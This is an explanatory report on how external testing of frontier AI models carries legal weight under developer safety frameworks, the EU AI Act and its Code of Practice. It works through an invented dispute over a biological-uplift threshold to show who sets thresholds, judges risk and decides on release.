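# Outside testing of frontier AI models in law, and who makes the final risk judgement

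## What does it mean for an outside test to have legal weight?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or close to the limit of what current systems can do. The companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and many also let outsiders run tests or examine how the company works. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have rules that require or encourage some form of outside scrutiny, and bills before the US Congress would go further. The rules differ widely in what happens after the outsider reports. An outside test has legal weight to the extent that somebody must act, or gains the power to act, because of it. That weight ranges from a little, when the developer must mention the test in a public document, to a lot, when a government can stop the release.

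Definitions of a frontier model differ. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the set of frontier models changes as the field advances. They prefer to measure capability rather than computing power because capability bears more directly on risk. EU regulators use computing power, which a developer can work out before the model exists. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the strictest EU duties apply to models that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. GPT-4 already exceeded that threshold.

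### Frameworks and risk thresholds

Most leading developers have a written policy on severe risks, which lawyers and researchers usually call a framework. In it, the developer sets risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which it must add safeguards or hold the model back. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and nine had conditions for halting a planned deployment.

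The wording of the thresholds for biological weapons leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In the versions that METR compared, OpenAI's threshold concerned "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's concerned a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, referred to an individual with "only introductory biology experience". The three companies described people with different backgrounds, and neither "meaningful" nor "significantly" was defined by a number.

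Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers also found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualified important steps like pausing development, and they often could not tell who inside the company made the final decision. The criteria are strict for such a young field, and a company may be more careful than its document suggests. But an outsider checking whether a company kept its promise has only the document to rely on.

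That mattered less while frameworks were purely voluntary. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act, must now give their frameworks to the regulator, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish theirs and comply with them. OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices correspond to both. Regulators are starting to judge companies against what began as internal policies, which the companies still write themselves.

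### Evaluation, audit and verification

External assessment means any examination of a model or its developer by someone outside the company. It takes at least three forms, which are used to answer different questions.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the evaluator might give one group of people the model and another group a search engine, set both the same task, and compare the results. An audit checks whether the developer has followed its own published framework, or the law. An auditor reads test records, interviews staff and finds out whether the promised safeguards were running on the promised date. A verification is a judgement on whether the framework is good enough to keep risk acceptable. A developer whose framework requires very little can easily pass an audit and still deserve to fail a verification. The scores that Stelling and colleagues awarded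 make this a practical concern.

The statutes and the research literature use terms such as "verification" and "audit" differently. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and "audit" to mean a wide-ranging exercise that combines verification with evaluation.

A test's legal weight is also separate from the strength of its evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Most outside assessors work from public information and public products. Those with deeper access usually get it through private contracts, and the developer can substantially influence when the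 assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. A legislature could therefore attach heavy consequences to a test that provides weak evidence. Voluntary tests can also produce useful evidence. The British and American government testing bodies have used them to find safety problems before release, and the developers fixed those problems.

### Four decisions

Talk of "independent testing" tends to run together four decisions that different people could make:

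- Who sets the risk threshold?
- Who produces the evidence about the model?
- Who makes the threshold judgement, that is, decides whether this model has crossed the threshold or whether its risk is acceptable?
- Who makes the release decision, that is, decides to deploy, restrict, delay or withdraw the model?

One company can define a risk level, gather the evidence, judge whether its model reaches that level and choose the response. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had written the definition of Critical, which covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It drew its conclusion from its own evaluations and expert assessments. It also chose to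 tighten security, monitor the model's actions and pause internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on further tests. Those testers could supply evidence, but the announcement gave them no vote on the risk judgement or the release.

Inside a company, too, different people can make the risk judgement and the release decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The release decision can even go against the risk judgement. Anthropic's 2026 framework commits it to a risk report every three to six months that gives its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can use such a report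 to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed.

A rule may also constrain a developer's decision without giving it to anyone else. Under the EU Code, as CSET describes it, developers choose how much risk is acceptable, but they must define it in advance and in measurable terms, so that they cannot loosen the standard just before a launch. Since April 2026, Anthropic's own rules have let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of its board, request external review of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This gives the Trust more influence over the evidence but does not give the reviewers the release decision.

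### A scale of legal weight

Rules on external assessment fall roughly into five steps, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. The developer must disclose whether it used outsiders. A line in the release document reading "no external testing" would satisfy the rule.
2. The developer must obtain an outside assessment. It hires an evaluator, receives the report, puts it in a drawer and releases the model.
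3. The developer must consider the assessment and explain its response. If it rejects the finding, it has to write down why.
4. The finding can trigger a regulator's power. An official reads the report, demands documents from the developer and may order it to restrict the model.
5. Release depends on the finding, or on an approval based on it. The model stays off the market until the evaluator clears it or an official signs.

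The duties to disclose and to obtain an assessment affect only the evidence for the threshold judgement, which the developer still makes. A duty to explain also leaves that judgement with the developer, but it creates a written record that a regulator or court may later use against the developer. How useful that record is depends on whether anyone with authority reads it.

Once a regulator can act on a finding, the developer still judges the risk first, but somebody else may judge it again. Timing matters a great deal because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), an order to withdraw comes too late, since anyone may already have a copy.

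The last step takes the final decision on release away from the developer, and it covers two different arrangements. In one, release depends on the evaluator's finding, so the evaluator in effect makes the threshold judgement, and a private firm may hold a power that people usually associate with the state. In the other, release depends on an official's approval, as it would under a government licence, so the evaluator again supplies evidence and the official judges.

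Two public bodies matter most for the upper half of the scale. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act and has more than 125 staff, according to the Commission's *European AI Office* page. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

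The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release under agreements with developers. NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The unit changed its name in 2026, and its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks but doesn't mention a power to block a release.

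### An invented case

An invented case helps show how the rules differ. A developer has a framework with a threshold for biological weapons. Its model crosses the threshold if novices who use it succeed at a set task at least 20 percentage points more often than novices who have only a search engine. The task is a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for the dangerous one. The framework forbids releasing a model that crosses the threshold until stronger safeguards are in place, and the developer does not have them yet.

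The developer hires an outside evaluator, who recruits 200 people and gives half of them the model and the other half the search engine. In the model group 35 people succeed, compared with 10 in the search engine group. The gap is 25 percentage points, and the evaluator reports that the model has crossed the threshold.

The developer accepts all these numbers but draws the opposite conclusion. Twenty people in each group had a biology degree, and the developer does not count biology graduates as novices. Among the graduates, 15 of the 20 with the model succeeded, compared with 2 of the 20 with the search engine. Without them, the gap between the groups shrinks to 15 points. The developer concludes that the model is below the threshold and plans to release it next month.

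| Who counts as a novice | Success with the model | Success with a search engine | Gap | Against the 20-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the trial (evaluator) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 25 points | Above |
| Only those without a biology degree (developer) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 15 points | Below |

The developer and the evaluator disagree honestly, because the framework does not define "novices". Real frameworks lend some support to each side. Anthropic's example of an undergraduate science degree favours the evaluator, and G42's "introductory biology experience" favours the developer. The margin of error for groups of this size is also about 11 points either way, so neither gap is clearly above or below 20. If the developer had to treat the threshold as crossed whenever it could not rule that out, as OpenAI did with Astra, it would have to hold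 the model back even on its own count. If somebody had to prove that the threshold had been crossed, the evaluator's count would not be enough.

There is no settled official method for resolving the dispute. CAISI published draft best practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model, only on 24 November 2026. The notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comments until 22 February.

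Suppose first that no law applies, only the contract between the two organisations. The developer set the threshold, and it makes both the threshold judgement and the release decision. The evaluator's role ends once it has provided the evidence. The model is released next month, and if the contract lets the developer keep the report confidential, the public never learns that the evaluator disagreed.

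## What does the EU Code of Practice require of external evaluators?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms that stem from those models' advanced capabilities and could spread across the EU market or society. The Code of Practice details how a company can do this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that independent experts wrote this voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025. It also says that the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose.

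The rules on external evaluators are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). The chapter sets out ten commitments, and its appendices contain much of the detail. A company that signs must have outsiders evaluate its models before release and give outsiders access again after release. It must also tell the AI Office whether and how the pre-release evaluators' input informed its decision, though it remains free to disagree with them.

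### Who has signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, and Brundage and colleagues name Meta and the Chinese AI companies as the notable absentees. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission says these providers are a small number, so the chapter probably has no practical effect on many of the 21.

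The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* explains that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. Brundage and colleagues say signatories are presumed to conform to the Act. The Code's drafters were more cautious and wrote that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements, but it must show this in another way, and it has made none of the promises to evaluators described below.

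### When a developer needs an outside evaluator

Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The analysis must include model evaluations. Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent outsiders must conduct evaluations in addition to the company's own, even if the company has a strong internal team.

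A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which Appendix 2 calls a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full assessment, with a Model Report (the risk report that goes to the AI Office). The signatory must also know the reference model well, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to pass three comparisons:

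- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the two, for example in design or safeguards, could materially increase the risk.

For example, a developer that releases a cheaper version of a model it assessed six months earlier needs no outside evaluator if the cheaper version is no better at anything dangerous. A new flagship model will usually fail the benchmark comparison for at least some risks. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model that has improved at hacking but not at biology could need an outside evaluator only for hacking.

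The signatory applies this test itself and justifies the result in its Model Report. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the signatory has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped. The newer model could therefore stay on the market for half a year without the evaluation it should have had. It is also unclear whether a model that used the exemption can serve as the reference for the next one, because a reference model must have completed the full process and the exemption removes part of it. If regulators allowed this, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one that no outsider had tested.

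A signatory is also excused if it searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must start the search early, and the drafters give the example of a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code sets no minimum fee or contract terms, so a company could make an offer that few good evaluators would accept. The company must justify the failure in its Model Report, which gives the AI Office something to check. Some good-faith searches will fail because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, there are still few qualified assessors.

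### How the duty changed during drafting

These exemptions were in dispute while the experts were writing the Code. They published a first draft in November 2024, which the European Commission released for comment. Stakeholders sent 354 responses to it and 336 to the second draft. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025. It narrowed the duty to use third-party evaluators and included a grace period until November 2025, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). This draft had a separate commitment on external assessment, with different measures for before and after a model's release.

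In its *Position Statement*, the think tank interface proposed that every signatory should need a third-party assessment unless a four-week search found nobody qualified. Industry lobbied for a weaker requirement. One submission on the third draft proposed making external assessment optional and encouraging it only where the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor.

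Each side got part of what it wanted in the final text. Outside evaluation became the default, and the example of a 20-business-day call matches interface's four weeks. Companies gained the exemption for models that add no risk, but not one for having enough in-house expertise. The drafters also removed the grace period, cut the 16 commitments for models with systemic risk to ten, and moved pre-release external evaluation into an appendix. The requirement still binds signatories, because they promise to carry out their evaluations as the appendix specifies.

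Before these final changes, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already committed signatory developers to determining for themselves whether their models' systemic risks were acceptable.

### Who counts as qualified and independent

Appendix 3.5 requires an outside evaluator to have significant expertise in the risk and technical experience in evaluating models, to have proper information security, and to agree to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to see. Appendix 3.4 adds indicative qualifications for the people on any evaluation team, such as a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method they designed, or three years of work in a directly relevant field.

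The Code treats an evaluator as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. An evaluator may earn a large share of its income from one developer, and the Code sets no threshold at which that becomes dependence. Brundage and colleagues write that assessors also depend on developers for access to future models, so they may avoid findings that could jeopardize it.

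The AI Office is still working on a standard for evaluators. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts asked the Office to clarify the scoring system and suggested how to judge financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. The AI Office says its current position may change. For now the developer selects its evaluator and explains in the Model Report how its choice meets the criteria, but a public score would make a weak choice easier to challenge.

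### What the developer owes the evaluator

A test can miss a dangerous ability if the evaluator has too little access. For example, a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be able to give detailed information about them if someone bypasses its safeguards, which an evaluator who sees only the refusals could miss. Appendix 3.4 therefore entitles evaluators to adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it runs).

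The evaluator should also receive enough computing power and engineering support, and relevant information such as the model's specification, training data and earlier test results. Engineering support matters because a software bug or an unnecessary refusal can make a model look less capable than it is. The access needed depends on the risk and the test, and the Code qualifies several items with "as appropriate". The developer may also consider the risk that deeper access poses to the model's security, and require background checks.

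The drafters give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. That period has to cover designing or adapting the evaluation, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. A company that needed both a full public search for evaluators and a full evaluation would have to begin at least eight weeks before release, and negotiating the contract would add to that. Because the figure is a guide, a developer that allows ten days has not automatically broken its commitment, but it would have to justify the choice. A trial that recruits human participants could well need more than 20 business days.

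Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise a developer could collect the test questions and train its next model to do well on them.

### Access after release

Measure 3.5 separately covers outside testing once the model is on the market. The signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its chain of thought if it has one, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory must also publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. Models that are similarly safe or safer are again exempt.

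These evaluators have protections that Appendix 3.5 does not give to those who test before release. The signatory may not retaliate against them for their testing or for publishing their findings, whether by legal means, such as suing them, or technical means, such as closing their accounts. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication for no more than 30 business days from when the signatory learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

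The protections are valuable because they let critical findings reach the public without the developer's consent, though by then people are already using the model. If a finding seriously undermines the developer's case for the model's safety, the developer must update its Model Report and reassess the risk, but the developer decides whether the finding is that serious.

### From the finding to the decision

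Measure 4.1 requires each signatory to define "systemic risk tiers", the Code's name for risk thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory explains in its framework why keeping to these tiers makes the risk acceptable. It can revise them later if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.

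The signatory then applies its own risk tiers to the evidence. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding, such as holding back, restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and reassessing the risks. This commitment is a real constraint on the signatory, but an outside evaluator's conclusion that a risk is unacceptable does not trigger it.

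| Decision | Who makes it under the Code | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the risk threshold | The developer | The framework, with a justification of the tiers |
| Producing the evidence | The developer's own team and external evaluators | Relevant evaluation results and any available external reports |
| The threshold judgement | The developer | A detailed justification, including the safety margin |
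| The release decision | The developer | An account of how it decided, including whether and how external evaluators' input informed it |

Measure 7.2(3) requires a developer to explain "whether and how" the evaluators' input informed its release decision, so the developer may answer that it did not. Measure 7.4 requires the developer to attach any available reports from the evaluators, or to justify having used no evaluators, but attaching a report does not mean endorsing it. The Code thus requires developers to obtain an outside evaluation and explain what they did with it, but not to agree with it.

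The developer must attach an external evaluator's report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so the report may be left out of the file. The results themselves would be harder to withhold, because Measure 7.3 separately requires all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and makes no exception for those from external evaluators.

An outside finding influences the substance of the decision mainly through the safety margin. Measure 4.1 requires developers to leave room for the limits of their evaluations, including the chance that a test failed to bring out everything the model can do. If a credible evaluator finds a larger effect than the company did, that is evidence of this uncertainty. The developer in the invented case could still leave out the biology graduates, but it would have to explain how a gap of 15 points, give or take 11, stays safely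 below a threshold of 20. But the developer also chooses the size of the margin, because the Code does not set it.

Some frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a company advance its models' capabilities because competitors are already deploying potentially unsafe systems. A developer with such a clause could fully accept an evaluator's finding and still proceed. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

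A signatory also does not have to wait for the AI Office to read anything before releasing a model. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the signatory's reasons for proceeding but need not include the external evaluators' reports, so the AI Office may have only the signatory's account of the evaluators' findings for up to three weeks after release.

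### Who checks the framework

The duty in Appendix 3.5 covers only evaluation. At least once a year after release, signatories must also assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. A verification and an audit would address these questions, but the Code lets the company answer them itself. A signatory with lenient tiers could therefore have outsiders test its models thoroughly without having any outsider assess whether the tiers make sense.

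The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk inside the company into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under the arrangement the drafters treat as sufficient, the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. An internal audit function checks the process, with outside help "as appropriate". Separating these roles may protect the person who takes an evaluator's warning seriously, but that person still works for the developer.

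### What the public can see

The AI Office receives the full Model Report, but the public may see only a summary. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary if and insofar as it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. It does not have to name the external evaluators, describe their access or mention any disagreement they expressed. A summary that does not mention external evaluators is therefore poor evidence that the developer used none.

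Outside rankings give a rough picture of practice. In *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared the testing practices of eight companies with the requirements of Appendices 3.4 and 3.5. The eight included Meta and three Chinese developers, so the Code is now used to assess even companies that did not sign it. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with diverse external testers. Three companies received failing grades, and two of them, Mistral and xAI, had signed the Safety and Security chapter. The grades cover safety in general, not compliance with the Code, but they are a reason not to treat a signature as proof of good practice.

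*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access to models and documents will not be enough for the AI Office. Developers also decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and the paper argues that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is only partly true of signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to record the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide the record if the AI Office asks. The public has no right to see these records, and Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

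The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, a deeper form of outside scrutiny in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, asks what these evaluators should be able to publish, on what grounds a developer could redact or delay their reports, and how to settle disputes over the scope of an assessment. It does not ask whether embedded evaluators should have any say in the release decision.

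## Can the European Commission overrule a developer's judgement?

The Commission can overrule a developer, though usually only once the model is on the market. The AI Act, which is binding law, lets the Commission examine the judgement that the Code leaves to the company, run its own tests on the model, and tell the company to restrict or withdraw it. By early December 2026, four months after these powers began, the Commission had asked more than 30 companies for information and had not restricted any model.

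### What the Act requires of every developer

Article 55 of the Act applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* contains four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model do something harmful);
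- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. The duty to use one comes from Appendix 3.5 of the Code, so it binds only signatories. Article 55 also does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, so the risk tiers that companies write for themselves matter a great deal.

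A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with these duties until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Under Article 55, a company that meets such a standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the regulator treats it as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. The article attaches no such presumption to the Code, so Brundage and colleagues went beyond the text when they wrote that signatories are presumed to conform. The Commission can still find that a signatory has not shown compliance, for example because the company's risk tiers are too lenient.

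A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In principle, the company could argue that its in-house testing is good enough without outside testers, but it would have no approved list of steps to cite. The Commission may still judge the company against the Code. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

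### Five steps from an alert to a fine

The Commission does not have to take all five steps, but some of them depend on earlier ones.

| Article | Step | Condition | How the provider can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel alerts the AI Office | The panel suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk | No right to respond at this stage |
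| 91 | The Commission requests documents or information | It needs them to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs them for its work | Written reply; the AI Office may hold talks first |
| 92 | The AI Office or appointed experts evaluate the model | The information from Article 91 is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | Objections to the choice of experts; the Office may hold talks first |
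| 93 | The Commission requests mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate; mitigation also requires an Article 92 evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern | Usually at least ten working days to comment; the provider can offer commitments in any talks |
| 101 | The Commission imposes a fine | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules or failed to comply with a request | Reply to preliminary findings, access to the file, review by the EU's Court of Justice |

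**Alerts.** The scientific panel advises the AI Office on the risks of general-purpose models. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to it for two-year terms, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel can issue a formal warning, or "qualified alert", if a simple majority of its members supports it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means 31 votes. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to set out the facts and its reasons, and lets it include information it gathered on its own initiative, so an evaluator's published report could prompt an alert. The Commission may act on the alert after informing the AI Board, but does not have to.

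Evaluators can also approach the AI Office directly. It has opened a complaint tool for the public and a confidential whistleblower channel for people who work with AI providers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Evaluators might use the whistleblower channel if they believe a developer hid their findings.

Under Article 91, the European Commission can request any additional information it needs to assess compliance, and the provider must supply it. Unlike the Code, the article makes no exception for evaluators' reports covered by confidentiality agreements. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In the invented case, the AI Office could ask for the evaluator's full report and for the records showing when the developer decided to exclude biology graduates.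 If the developer decided this only after seeing the results, its argument would look much weaker.

The AI Office can test a model, after consulting the AI Board, if the developer's answers are insufficient or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to run these tests on its behalf.

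The access rules are much stronger than those in the Code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedures, allows access to the model's weights, its source code and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The European Commission decides which of these an evaluation needs. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot see the testers' questions.

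Under the same regulation, when the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must take into account any contracts between the expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management, staff or resources. An evaluator that a developer hired under the Code in spring may therefore be a poor candidate for the Commission in autumn. The rule doesn't disqualify such an evaluator automatically, but because there are few qualified assessors, it could noticeably shrink the pool. The Commission normally selects experts through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which makes them the quickest choice in an urgent case.

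The provider can object to an expert in writing. To have the appointment ended because the expert does not meet the criteria, it must prove this "manifestly and unequivocally", so a company is unlikely to remove a critical tester simply by complaining.

### When an outside finding gains legal force

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request mitigation measures if an evaluation "carried out in accordance with Article 92" has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. An evaluation that the developer commissioned does not meet this condition.

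Suppose two evaluators, one hired by the developer and one appointed by the Commission, run the trial in the invented case and both find a gap of 25 percentage points. Under the Code, the developer can explain why it disagrees with the evaluator it hired and release the model anyway. But if the finding from the Commission's evaluator raises serious enough concern, the Commission can require stronger safeguards, and the developer risks a fine if it refuses.

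Commission officials, rather than the Commission's expert, decide whether the concern is serious and what to do about it. Under the Act, they assess whether there is a systemic risk at EU level, which is a different test from the developer's. They therefore do not have to settle whether biology graduates count as novices under the developer's framework, and they could find the risk unacceptable even if the developer had applied its own threshold correctly.

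The law is less clear on the strongest measures. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and it does not expressly require an Article 92 evaluation first. Read literally, this means a report from the developer's own evaluator could help justify a withdrawal. But the Commission would not have designed or supervised the evaluator's test, and without further evidence it would probably struggle to defend a withdrawal in court.

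Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and the appointment of an EU representative, but not with Article 55, which covers risk assessment. The Commission therefore cannot use that provision to make a company improve a poor risk assessment. It would have to use one of the other measures or fine the company for breaking Article 55.

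### The provider's defence

Many disputes will probably end in negotiation. Before requesting information, access or a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If, during talks about a measure, the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer in the invented case might, for example, offer to block detailed laboratory questions until its stronger safeguards were ready, and both sides would then have shaped the release decision.

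If there is no agreement, the provider has procedural rights before the Commission imposes a measure. A recital (an introductory paragraph explaining the law), reproduced by Springlex (2024), gives providers the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Under that article, a company normally has at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

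Providers have more detailed protections when the Commission wants to fine them. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, and can ask for access to the Commission's file. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the cap on fines is 3% of turnover instead of €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company made in a code of practice. This gives companies another reason to sign one, although breaking a commitment could presumably count against them. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

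The Act calls measures under Article 93 "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores them. It can also fine a company that refuses to give it access to a model.

### Review without prior approval

A developer still does not need permission to release a model. The AI Office does not have to approve the Model Report, and under Measure 7.7 of the Code the developer can in some cases submit it after the release.

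A dispute could therefore last for months while people use the model. If the full report came 15 business days after release, an evaluation took another 20 and the provider then had 10 to comment, nine weeks would have passed. This excludes the time needed to read the report, request more information, choose experts and recruit people for a trial.

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, which can include preventing a model from being made available on the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding (one that holds at first sight) that the provider has broken the Act. An alarming test result would not be enough unless it also pointed to an infringement, such as a failure to mitigate a known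 risk.

This power is the closest EU law comes to blocking a release in advance. It is a veto rather than a licence, because the developer can release the model unless the Commission intervenes. The Act called for detailed Commission rules on evaluations and on proceedings that lead to fines, and a company could also challenge the power itself by arguing that keeping a model off the market goes beyond both.

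### Models that are still in testing

Lawyers disagree about how far these powers apply before a model's release, when an evaluator's warning would be most useful. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which is hard to do if the duty begins only at release.

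The Commission takes the broad view, telling Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that providers must assess and mitigate risk from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines for providers also extends the rules to some models that companies use internally, such as those essential for providing a service to others. According to Stan, the Commission can use its power to evaluate models before they are released.

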